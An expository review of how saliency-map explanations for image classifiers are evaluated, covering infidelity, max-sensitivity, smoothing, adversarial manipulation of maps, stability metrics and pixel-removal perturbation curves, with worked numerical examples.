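The mistake is easy to fix. Applying the triangle inequality to the root-mean-square errors, instead of expanding the squares, gives a factor of C₂ / (1 − √C₁)². This version holds for any C₁ below 1 and is never weaker than the original. But when C₁ is 0.71, the factor is about 40 times C₂, so the result would rarely be useful.

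Even with C₁ below 1/4, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁, and only relative to the average infidelity over the region. Yeh and colleagues say that this average is usually very close to the infidelity at x, but in the two-feature example it is 0.248, noticeably lower than the 0.320 at x. C₁ is 0.026 and C₂ is 0.49 at this input, so the factor is 0.73 and the theorem limits the smoothed map's infidelity to 0.180. The true value is 0.158.

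Another result, in an appendix, explains why very unstable maps tend to have high infidelity at some input. If a map's predictions change a lot between two neighbouring inputs but the model's responses hardly change, the predictions can't be right at both. For example, at (1, 0.98) the gradient predicts that lowering x₁ by 1 will reduce the output by 1, but the output falls by only 0.02. At (0.98, 1) the gradient correctly predicts no fall.

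### What happened on real images

Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour images (CIFAR-10) and photographs (ImageNet). For each image, they averaged 200 maps, adding uniform noise of up to 0.2 to every input value. They estimated infidelity from 1,000 perturbations, after multiplying each map by the constant that gave it the best score.

The experiments used two kinds of perturbation. The one for maps of rates moved the whole image to a blank reference with random noise added. The one for maps of contributions removed a random square of pixels, because removing scattered single pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain.

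| Images and type of map | Method | Max-sensitivity, original | Max-sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, original | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rates | Gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, rates | Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
| MNIST, contributions | Gradient | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, contributions | Gradient | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
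| CIFAR-10, contributions | Integrated gradients | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| ImageNet, contributions | Gradient | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, contributions | Integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Infidelity values are comparable only within a row. The perturbations differ between rates and contributions, and infidelity is in squared units of model score, so an infidelity of 16 on CIFAR-10 isn't necessarily worse than 0.25 on ImageNet.

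Yeh and colleagues conclude that smoothing improves both scores for every method and dataset. The results on digits strongly support this. For the gradient's map of rates, max-sensitivity fell by 73% and infidelity by 55%. The evidence from the other datasets is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the gradient's max-sensitivity didn't change to two decimal places. On ImageNet, smoothing roughly halved max-sensitivity, but infidelity barely changed, falling from 0.25 to 0.24 for the gradient. These are averages over 50 images, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be noise. It is safer to conclude that moderate smoothing made maps of photographs much more stable without visibly worsening infidelity.

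In the same experiments, a map could score well on infidelity and badly on max-sensitivity. Yeh and colleagues used regression on 20,000 perturbations to compute the map that minimises infidelity for square removal. On ImageNet, this map had by far the lowest infidelity of any method, 0.04, but also the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33. On the digits, it had the best score on both measures. Its low infidelity is expected, because it was fitted to the same kind of perturbation used in the scoring. Its instability on photographs is more informative, because it shows that the map with the best predictions can still change a great deal between neighbouring images.

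### Too much smoothing

Smoothing over a large enough region would give nearly the same map for neighbouring inputs, regardless of how the model behaved at x. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on the digits, max-sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

The input (1, 0.98) can't reproduce this pattern, because the two features are almost equal and heavy smoothing leads to (0.5, 0.5), a sensible answer there. At (1, 0.2), x₁ matters much more. Removing x₁ lowers the score by 0.8, removing x₂ does nothing, and removing both lowers it by 1. With the three removals equally likely, the gradient's infidelity depends on the smoothing radius as follows:

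| Smoothing radius | Smoothed gradient | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | (1, 0) | 0.013 |
| 0.78 | (0.88, 0.12) | 0.005 |
| 2 | (0.68, 0.32) | 0.028 |
| Extremely large | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.087 |

Smoothing has no effect up to a radius of 0.4, because the noise is too small for x₂ to exceed x₁. Just above that radius, averaging across the line x₁ = x₂ helps, because the gradient overstates the effect of removing x₁. At larger radii, the map gives x₂ credit for the model's behaviour at inputs very different from (1, 0.2).

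Smoothing also makes this map slightly less stable. The gradient's max-sensitivity at (1, 0.2) is zero for a radius of 0.02, since no neighbour that close can cause a flip. Smoothing with a radius of 0.78 raises it to 0.018. The first theorem allows this because it compares the smoothed map with the average over the region, not with the original map at x. Smoothing can therefore add some instability at an input in a stable area if its surroundings are less stable.

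### Whether stability costs faithfulness

Yeh and colleagues saw an opportunity to improve both scores, but several later papers describe a trade-off. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that a stable model gives stable explanations with no loss of faithfulness, but that smoothing the explanations of an unstable model may make them less faithful. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, note that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. They argue that methods that smooth the explanation explain a surrogate, a smoother stand-in for the network, and they measure the resulting "explanation gap".

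SmoothGrad averages the gradients around x, which gives the gradient of a surrogate model whose score at x is the average of the original scores around x. The smoothed map is therefore an exact local description of this blurred model. How well it describes the original model depends on the size of the changes it is supposed to predict.

The table shows how the infidelity of four maps of rates varies across three choices of I in the two-feature example at (1, 0.98).

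| Map | One feature lowered by 0.01 (in ten-thousandths) | One feature removed | One or both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (1, 0) | 0 | 0.480 | 0.320 |
| Smoothed gradient (0.549, 0.451) | 0.20 | 0.238 | 0.158 |
| Occlusion (0.02, 0) | 0.48 | 0 | 0.320 |
| Zero map (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.333 |

Smoothing halves the infidelity for removals, but for tiny changes the gradient is already perfect and smoothing can only make it worse. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) takes gradient matching as one definition of faithfulness, so any smoothing that alters the gradient reduces faithfulness under that definition. Yeh and colleagues used large perturbations, for which the unsmoothed gradient was already a poor predictor. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from this difference in definitions.

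A staircase-like function from Yeh and colleagues shows why smoothing can help for larger changes to the input. At (20, 11.9) its score is 16 and its gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that the second feature is irrelevant, but raising that feature to 15.9 raises the score to 18. Smoothing over a very large region gives a gradient close to (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts the rise of 2. If the second feature changed by only 0.05, the score would stay at 16, as the original gradient predicts, and the smoothed gradient would be wrong.

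The column for single removals shows a problem with infidelity itself. The zero map scores 0.0002, almost perfect, because removing one feature hardly changes the model's output. Infidelity therefore rules out a zero map only if I includes perturbations that change the output substantially. Small occlusions could cause the same problem in photographs, which contain a lot of redundancy.

Part of the improvement from smoothing may also come from scale. Halving the gradient map to (0.5, 0) lowers its infidelity in the last column from 0.320 to 0.160, almost exactly what smoothing achieves, but the map still gives x₂ no credit and still flips. Yeh and colleagues avoid this problem by first rescaling each map optimally. The gradient then scores 0.160 and the smoothed gradient 0.107, which is about as low as any map can score for these three removals. With this correction, smoothing cuts infidelity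 by a third instead of a half.

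## Separating an unstable explanation from an unstable model

A saliency map can change sharply between neighbouring inputs because the attribution method is erratic, or because the model works differently at the two inputs. Max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map within a small radius, doesn't distinguish between these causes.

For max(x₁, x₂), the gradient's high max-sensitivity comes entirely from the model. The gradient is (1, 0) at the input (1, 0.98) and (0, 1) at the nearby input (0.98, 1), and it is correct at both.

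### Attacks on explanations

Much of the interest in stability metrics comes from deliberate attacks on saliency maps. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had classified correctly. They looked for changes to the photographs, too small for a person to notice, that would alter the map but not the predicted class. They attacked gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input.

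Their search works as follows:

1. Choose a measure of damage, such as how far the map's centre of mass moves or how much importance the original top pixels lose.
2. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that increases the damage.
3. Undo any part of the change that exceeds the limit, which was 8 brightness steps out of 255 in the strongest attacks.
4. Repeat this 300 times, then keep the most damaging image that still has the original predicted class.

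In a ReLU network, step 2 fails for gradient maps because the gradient is constant between jumps, so the search has no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search, then tested the resulting images on the original network.

When random noise moved each pixel value up or down by 8, the 1,000 most important pixels overlapped with the original 1,000 by less than 30% on average, for all three methods. Perturbations found by search changed the maps far more. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the maps now highlighted a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

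The 30% figure overstates the effect of random noise. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 image would overlap by only about 2%, so a large part of the ranking survived. The overlap score also counts a pixel swapped for its neighbour as a complete miss, even if a person would see the same heatmap. According to an appendix, random noise changed small patches of the maps but didn't substantially change their overall shape.

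Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the maps to the fragility of the network rather than to a fault in the attribution methods, because the gradient correctly describes the network at both the original and the altered image. This distinction doesn't help some users, such as the doctor they imagine using a map to decide where to take a biopsy. If an invisible change to the image can move the highlighted area, the map is a poor guide, whether the network or the attribution method is responsible.

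Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose a target map in advance. They adjusted an image to minimise the squared difference between its map and the target map, plus a multiple of the squared difference between the network's new and original outputs. The second term covers the network's whole output, so the attack has to preserve the probabilities of all classes as well as the top label.

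They ran this attack on VGG-16 with 100 images for each of six attribution methods, using the map of another randomly chosen photograph as the target. In one case, a picture of a dog received the map of a cat. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, the predicted class of every image stayed the same, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. The attack also worked on three other network designs. Nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs can therefore have almost any map.

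### Why curvature matters

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attacks with geometry. Inputs with the same model score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. If the gradient changes direction a lot over a short distance, the surface must be sharply curved there.

For max(x₁, x₂), the contour for a score of 1 is a right angle with its corner at (1, 1). If the input moves along this contour from (1, 0.98) up to (1, 1) and then left to (0.98, 1), the gradient turns by 90 degrees at the corner while the score stays at exactly 1.

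For smooth networks, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that between two points on a surface of constant output, the gradient's direction changes by at most the largest curvature times the distance along the surface. That distance can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two inputs that look almost identical may still have very different saliency maps. In a ReLU network, these surfaces have corners where the curvature is infinite, so the theorem gives no limit.

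Curvature also explains the upper bound of H × r that Yeh and colleagues give for the gradient's max-sensitivity, where H limits the norm of the matrix of second derivatives. This matrix, called the Hessian and written ∇²f, is the gradient's rate of change. Adding it up along the straight line from x to x + δ gives the total change in the gradient:

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇²f(x + tδ) δ dt

The norm of the integral is at most H × ‖δ‖, and ‖δ‖ is at most r, which gives the bound. Here r is an L2 radius, which can be hundreds of times the L∞ radius for a colour photograph, so the bound is very loose unless H is tiny.

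A smooth version of the two-feature model illustrates the bound. max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and softplus replaces ReLU(z) with log(1 + exp(βz)) / β, where a smaller β gives a gentler bend. The Hessian's norm is then at most β/2. The table uses the input (1, 0.98) and lets each feature move by up to 0.02, so the L2 radius is 0.028.

| Model | Gradient map | Max-sensitivity | Upper bound |
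|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | 1.414 | None |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.88, 0.12) | 1.077 | 1.414 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.505, 0.495) | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The attribution method is the same in every row. Only the model changes, and max-sensitivity falls by a factor of 100.

Dombrowski and colleagues use this substitution as a defence, leaving the classifier unchanged but computing its maps from a softplus copy with β around 1. This made targeted attacks much harder, even for an attacker who knew about the defence. Each map takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs both for every noisy copy of the image. However, as with other forms of smoothing, the map describes a smoothed version of the network rather than the network itself.

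### Training a more stable model

The alternative is to make the network itself less sharply curved. Adversarial training does this indirectly, by training a network on images altered to cause as much error as possible within a small limit ε. Yeh and colleagues relate it to curvature with an upper bound:

adversarial loss ≤ ordinary loss + ε × average gradient norm + (ε²/2) × average of the largest Hessian norm near each input

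They infer that adversarial training penalises large gradients and large Hessians. The inequality alone doesn't establish this, because training lowers the left-hand side, and a quantity can fall while an upper bound on it stays where it was. Their experiment is better evidence. They compared an ordinary network for handwritten digits with an adversarially trained one, using maps of contributions:

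| Method | Max-sensitivity, ordinary | Max-sensitivity, adversarially trained | Infidelity, ordinary | Infidelity, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.32 | 0.21 | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 1.82 | 0.13 | 1.88 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.05 | 0.16 | 1.78 | 0.21 |
| Shapley values | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 0.14 |

In this experiment, changing the model reduced max-sensitivity far more than changing the explanation method. The gradient's max-sensitivity is eleven times lower on the adversarially trained network than on the ordinary one, while using SmoothGrad on the ordinary network lowers it by only about a fifth.

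These numbers are safest to compare within a row. The gradient scores 0.56 on ordinary digits in the main results by Yeh and colleagues but 2.32 here, while Shapley values score 0.35 in both places. The gradient-based rows here were probably on a different scale. If those maps kept their original lengths, some of the improvement may reflect smaller gradients in the adversarially trained network. Infidelity has a similar problem, since it tends to be lower for a network with smaller output scores. But Shapley values, which don't show the same discrepancy, also became more stable, by about a third.

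A max-sensitivity score therefore depends on both the explanation method and the model. A benchmark that tests several methods on one network can't show how stable any of them would be on another.

### Comparing inputs with the same prediction

In their version of max-sensitivity, Bhatt and colleagues try to take the model into account by using only neighbours within radius r that have the same model output as the input, which for a classifier means the same predicted class. The neighbours must also be real examples from the dataset, whereas Yeh and colleagues use copies of the input with added noise.

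Using real examples avoids unnatural inputs, but it needs a dataset with enough examples close together. This is feasible for small tables of data. For photographs, a radius of 0.1 would usually contain no other image, since two different photographs nearly always differ by more than that in at least one pixel.

Bhatt and colleagues compared six methods on tabular data. Integrated gradients was the most stable on Adult, a collection of census records, with a maximum of 0.019. On Iris, a small set of flower measurements, it was the second least stable at 0.495, and the plain gradient was the most stable at 0.068. The radius was 2 for Adult and 0.2 for Iris, so the numbers aren't comparable between datasets. But the change in ranking again shows how much stability depends on the model and data.

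Requiring two inputs to have the same predicted class is a weak condition, because a model can give that class a probability of 51% at one input and 99% at the other. The attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues left the predicted class unchanged, so this requirement wouldn't exclude their images.

### Dividing by the change in the model

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) argues that a map should be allowed to change more when the model's behaviour changes more. The researchers trained a small network on a standard two-dimensional dataset of points arranged in circles, then made slightly perturbed copies of some points. All the copies kept their predicted class, but some had representations (the activity of the hidden neurons) far from those of the original point and close to those of the opposite class.

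They propose three scores, each of which divides the relative change in the map by a measure of how much something else changed:

- Relative input stability divides by the relative change in the input.
- Relative representation stability divides by the relative change in a hidden layer.
- Relative output stability divides by the change in the model's logits.

Each score is the maximum over neighbours with the same predicted class, and higher values mean less stability. The denominator can't fall below a small constant, ε_min, which prevents division by zero.

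Shapley values for max(x₁, x₂) can serve as an example. When the input moves from (1, 0.98) to (0.98, 1), the map moves from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). Dividing each change by the original value gives relative changes of about 4% in both entries, with a combined L2 norm of 0.0566. The three scores for this neighbour are:

| Score | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | 0.0286 | 1.98 |
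| Relative representation stability, hidden units x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | 2.00 | 0.028 |
| Relative output stability, ε_min = 0.001 | 0.001 | 56.6 |
| Relative output stability, ε_min = 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 566 |

The model's switch from one feature to the other shows up in the hidden layer, where x₁ − x₂ goes from 0.02 to −0.02, a relative change of 200%. The output doesn't change, so relative output stability depends entirely on the choice of ε_min.

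Real networks have the same problem. With thousands of features, there are always directions in which the output hardly changes, and a maximum over neighbours favours those directions. Multiplying all the logits by ten would also divide the score by ten wherever ε_min isn't in use, although the predicted classes would stay the same.

The representation score depends on how the network computes its function. For positive inputs, max(x₁, x₂) is also half the sum of ReLU(x₁ + x₂), ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). With these three hidden units, the denominator rises to 2.83 and the score falls from 0.028 to 0.020, even though the model's output and the map stay the same for every positive input.

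All three scores also divide by each feature's original importance. For the gradient map (1, 0), this means dividing by zero, and ε_min doesn't prevent this because it applies only to the denominator of the overall ratio. Saliency maps of images often contain many values close to zero, so unimportant pixels could dominate the result.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six attribution methods and a random control on records of bank clients, criminal defendants and census respondents. They perturbed 100 test points from each dataset 50 times each. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output scores, by 12.7% on average. They also report that relative input stability was lower than the other two scores for every method. This difference is weak evidence about the methods, because the three scores have denominators that measure different things.

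The type of perturbation also affects how stable an explanation appears. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes Pawlicki's work on the stability of SHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values. Shuffling feature values disturbed the explanations more than inserting medians or adding Gaussian noise did, though the results varied between datasets.

### Generating inputs with similar outputs

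In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) want a stability score that doesn't depend on how well the model was trained. They object that small random changes to an input can have a large effect on the model. For one image, adding uniform noise of up to 0.05 to the pixels caused misclassification about half the time, and noise of up to 0.06 caused it 85% of the time.

They define an input as similar to x if it lies within distance ρ of x and its logit for the predicted class differs from x's by at most δ. Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR) is the average L2 difference between the map of x and the maps of similar inputs, whereas max-sensitivity takes the largest difference.

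To find similar inputs, they train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks compete. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The "real" images here are about 1,500 copies of x, so the generator learns to produce images that resemble x. Two other terms in its training loss concern the logit and the predicted class.

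The logit term doesn't match the definition. It is zero when the logit has fallen by δ or more, and positive otherwise. With δ = 5, the value used for the example images, an exact copy of x incurs a penalty of 5, while an image whose logit has fallen by 8 incurs none, although the definition excludes it. No term enforces the distance ρ either. The other terms pull the generator back towards x, and Kiourti and colleagues report that the generated images did stay within δ. Still, the average covers only images that balance these opposing terms, and they may not represent all similar inputs.

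A difference of 5 is also a loose threshold for calling outputs similar. If the other logits stay fixed, lowering the predicted class's logit by 5 divides its odds by about 148, which would reduce a predicted probability of 99.9% to about 87%.

For their main test, Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a bad model on each of three datasets, stopping the bad ones after one or two passes through the training data:

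| Dataset | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, badly trained |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1% | 69.0% |
| Small colour images (CIFAR-10) | 83.9% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% |

OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order on both models, but average sensitivity, as defined by Bhatt and colleagues, did not. On CIFAR-10, for example, average sensitivity ranked integrated gradients last on the good model and fourth on the bad one. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that OSR separates the weaknesses of the attribution method from those of the model.

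A constant ranking is weak evidence for this. OSR's definition doesn't rescale the maps, so a method whose numbers are always small would get a good score on any model. A metric that measured only the size of the maps could also produce a constant ranking. It is also unclear why the ranking should be constant, since one method may work better than another on models with a particular kind of irregularity.

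The method is slow because it trains a separate GAN for each input. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray, so 1,000 images take roughly 13 hours for CIFAR-10 and 50 hours for chest X-rays. All attribution methods can share the generated images, but each new model requires new GANs because the training loss includes the model's logits.

### Whether equal outputs mean equal reasons

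OSR and relative output stability both assume that a model's output indicates its reasons. The two-feature model is a counterexample, because its score stays the same when a different feature starts to determine it. Both metrics would penalize the gradient for changing, even though the change is correct.

Models with identical outputs on real data can also have very different gradient maps. Suppose x₁ and x₂ come from two sensors that always agree. The models f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = 100x₁ − 99x₂ then have identical outputs on all real data, but their gradient maps are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99). *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves in general that if realistic inputs form a surface within the space of all possible inputs, a function defined on that surface can be extended to the whole space with freely chosen derivatives in the directions perpendicular to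 the surface. Someone could therefore train a model to have misleading gradient maps without changing its outputs on realistic inputs.

In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Hanxiao Tan tests whether the features that most affect the prediction also most affect the map, rather than whether the map changes little. The procedure hides random groups of pixels 5,000 times per image and records how much the prediction and the map change each time. It then computes how strongly each group affects the prediction and how strongly it affects the map, and correlates the two lists. Repeating the procedure with groups of the network's weights instead of pixels tests whether the prediction and the map depend on the same parts of the network.

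On handwritten digits, every method except Grad-CAM had an average correlation above 0.6 in the pixel test. The correlations were much lower on CIFAR-10, where DeepLIFT had the highest at 0.35 and LRP fell from 0.61 to about zero, no better than a random map. A different network was used for each dataset, so the drop may come from the images, the network or both.

Unlike max-sensitivity, this test gives an arbitrary constant map a bad score, which is an advantage, but it also gives a bad score to a constant map that is correct. In the linear model f = 10x₁ + x₂, hiding x₁ changes the prediction far more than hiding x₂ would, but the gradient map is correctly (10, 1) for every input. Tan also acknowledges that hiding pixels can create images unlike any in the network's training data, and that its predictions and maps may both be unreliable for those images.

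## Perturbation curves that remove the most relevant pixels first

Infidelity uses perturbations that the evaluator chooses in advance, whereas a perturbation curve removes pixels in the order the saliency map ranks them, starting with the most relevant. The model's score should fall steeply if the highest-ranked pixels are the ones the model relies on.

### From single pixels to regions

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and this way of testing it, which they called pixel flipping. They used handwritten digits, in which nearly every pixel is close to black or white, so they could flip a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. For 1,011 threes and 983 fours, they flipped the pixels with the highest relevance first and averaged the network's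 predictions. The prediction for the correct digit fell sharply, but it fell much more slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was close to zero.

In another run, they flipped only high-scoring pixels outside the digit. The prediction again fell quickly, and the threes turned into eights, so the blank areas mattered to the network. But flipping a blank pixel adds ink, so the procedure drew the missing strokes of an eight as well as removing evidence for a three.

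Photographs are harder because a coloured pixel has no obvious opposite. Bach and colleagues point out that a grey box would hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur. Later in 2015, Samek and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, extended the method to photographs with region perturbation, which replaces small squares of pixels with random colours. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) covers an older kind of classifier that works on descriptors, which are numerical summaries of small image patches. It replaces descriptors instead of pixels because changing one pixel alters every descriptor that covers it.

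### The procedure and its score

Region perturbation works as follows:

1. Compute the map for the class that the model predicts, and rank the regions of the image by it.
2. Replace all the pixels in the highest-ranked region.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record its score for the original class.
4. Replace the next region too, leaving the earlier replacements in place, and continue for L steps.
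5. Average the results over many images.

Samek and colleagues call this order most relevant first (MoRF), as opposed to starting with the least relevant regions. They summarise the curve with the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which is the average drop in score:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), summed over k = 0 to L and averaged over images

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements. A higher AOPC is better.

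Take the model f = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ + 0·x₄ at the input (1, 1, 1, 1), with zero as the replacement value:

| Order of removal | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ (correct) | 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.66 |
| Random (average of all orders) | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.50 |
| x₄, x₃, x₂, x₁ (reversed) | 1, 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0.34 |

In the correct order, the drops are 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 1, which average 0.66. This is the highest AOPC any map can get on this model. If the four weights were all 0.25, every order would score 0.50, so the test couldn't distinguish good maps from bad ones.

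Only the ranking affects the result. As Shanklin and colleagues note in their formal restatement of AOPC, the original ranking determines which regions are missing at each step. The maps (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0), (100, 2, 1, 0) and (4, 3, 2, 1) therefore all score 0.66, although the second greatly exaggerates x₁ and the third gives credit to x₄, which the model ignores. Infidelity would penalise both errors. A good AOPC is evidence that a map orders its features sensibly, but not that its values are meaningful.

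### The 2015 comparison

Samek and colleagues compared LRP, sensitivity analysis and deconvolution maps with a random ordering of regions. Sensitivity analysis is their name for scoring each pixel by the size of the gradient across its three colour channels. Deconvolution, a method by Zeiler and Fergus, passes a signal backwards through the network and discards its negative parts at each ReLU.

The experiments used 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs of objects, and the scene collections MIT Places and SUN397. They replaced 100 regions of each image with uniform random noise. Each region was a 9 by 9 pixel square covering 0.157% of the image, so the replaced regions covered 15.7% in total. The procedure was repeated ten times to reduce the effect of chance, which required about five million runs of the model for each ranking on each dataset.

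LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. The gradient did worst. It beat random order on MIT Places, at least in the early steps, but fell below random order on SUN397.

The methods' lead over random order was much larger on ImageNet than on the scene datasets. Samek and colleagues suggest that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, which resembles the case of four equal weights. AOPC also correlated with a network's performance as they trained it on CIFAR-10, so an AOPC measured on one model is a poor benchmark for a method applied to another.

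### Why the gradient fell below random order

Samek and colleagues used the same classifier, trained on MIT Places, for both scene datasets. They argue that SUN397 images lie outside its training data, so the gradient describes small variations of the model in a region where it was not properly trained. They expect LRP and deconvolution to suffer less because these methods explain the prediction more globally.

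This is plausible, and using one classifier for both datasets removes one possible confounder. But the datasets may differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't check whether the gradient would recover with a classifier trained on SUN397. Filling regions with noise also makes images from every dataset less like the training data.

A gradient's ranking can score below a random order even when the gradient is exactly right. In the investment model from Ancona and colleagues, the gradient ranks the $1,000 investment above the $100,000 one. Removing the smaller investment first gives an AOPC of $41,667, while the opposite order gives $73,333 and a random order averages $57,500. The gradient's ranking scores lower because the test measures the effect of removing a feature, while the gradient measures the effect of changing it slightly.

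Samek and colleagues similarly write that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem". But this mismatch also exists on MIT Places, so it can't by itself explain why the gradient did worse on SUN397. We still need their explanation, or some other difference between the datasets, to account for that result.

### Whether the test favours relevance propagation

Largely the same researchers developed LRP and the test, so they address the suspicion that the test favours LRP. They argue that region perturbation assumes only that a good map ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification. It does not use LRP's conservation principle, which requires the pixel values to add up to the model score. They add that their setup slightly disfavours LRP, because they designed LRP for classifiers where a score of zero means maximum uncertainty, which isn't true of the classifiers used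 here.

The argument about conservation is correct, because AOPC ignores the sizes of the numbers. But the test can still suit LRP's purpose better than the gradient's. For a linear model with weights wᵢ and no constant term, Samek and colleagues show in their 2020 review that the basic form of LRP gives each feature the value wᵢxᵢ. The score falls by exactly this amount when the feature is set to zero, so ranking by it gives the highest possible AOPC for zero replacement. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) notes that sensitivity analysis of such a model returns wᵢ² or |wᵢ|, which ignores whether the feature is present. If random noise replaces the features instead, the expected fall is wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the noise's mean, so LRP fits the test less exactly.

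LRP was also the only method in the comparison whose maps had signs, which can greatly affect the AOPC. Suppose the weight of x₄ in the four-feature model changes from 0 to −0.6, so x₄ counts against the class and the score is 0.4. Ranking by signed contribution gives an AOPC of 0.54. Ranking by absolute value removes x₄ first, which raises the score to 1, and the AOPC is −0.02, well below the random average of 0.20. The missing signs may have hurt the gradient's result, but they can't fully explain it, because the deconvolution maps were also unsigned and still beat random order.

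The experiment left out two obvious competitors, gradient times input and occlusion. Multiplying the gradient by the input would have restored the signs and, in a linear model, produced the same map as LRP. Occlusion, which is itself based on removal, would have been harder to beat than a plain gradient. The experiment is good evidence that destroying the regions LRP found lowered the score faster than destroying those chosen by the other two methods, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that LRP better explains the network's decision.

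### Region size

Samek and colleagues chose 9 by 9 pixel regions partly because they roughly match the size of the network's filters, and partly because 100 of them cover a significant share of the image. In the 2017 journal version of the paper, *Evaluating the Visualization of What a DNN Has Learned*, they repeated the test with squares 1, 3, 5 and 19 pixels wide. LRP came first at every size. Deconvolution beat the gradient only at 9 and 19 pixels, so its second place in the main result depends on the region size.

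They explain the change in ranking by the size of the filters, which are 11 pixels wide. Deconvolution maps look like pictures of filters, and destroying a single pixel hardly affects a filter's response, while destroying a region about the size of the filter does. But if each test again had 100 steps, the total area removed also varied, from about 0.2% of the image for single pixels to about 70% for the largest squares, so the change in ranking could come from either the size of each region or the total area removed.

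The way regions are ranked might also matter. According to *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (2020), region flipping uses the relevance of a region's central pixel, which ignores the other 80 pixels of a 9 by 9 square. This is harmless for a smooth map, but in a speckled gradient map, one pixel's value is a poor guide to the values around it, so the order of the regions becomes partly random. The problem disappears when each region is a single pixel, and in that case the gradient did beat deconvolution. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) describes a common alternative that adds up the map's values over each group of pixels.

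Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that removing one or a few pixels at a time can have adversarial effects, where a tiny change misleads the model without removing much visible content. Removing larger regions avoids this and takes fewer runs of the model, but it gives a coarser curve.

### Number of steps

Stopping early restricts the test to the top of the ranking. With two steps instead of four, the original four-feature model gives an AOPC of 0.43 for the correct order, 0.25 for random order and 0.07 for the reversed order. Swapping x₃ and x₄ no longer changes the AOPC. Samek and colleagues consider this acceptable because the order of irrelevant regions is usually of no interest.

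The stopping point can also decide which method scores best, because curves may cross. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues compared occlusion, integrated gradients and LRP on two networks. The curve for integrated gradients fell by far the most steeply at first, then levelled off, while the other two methods kept removing evidence until none was left. In one example, a photograph of a dog had lost most of its score after 10% of the flipping, yet it looked almost intact. They conclude that integrated gradients had in effect built an adversarial example, by finding the pixels the network was most sensitive to but not the whole pattern it used.

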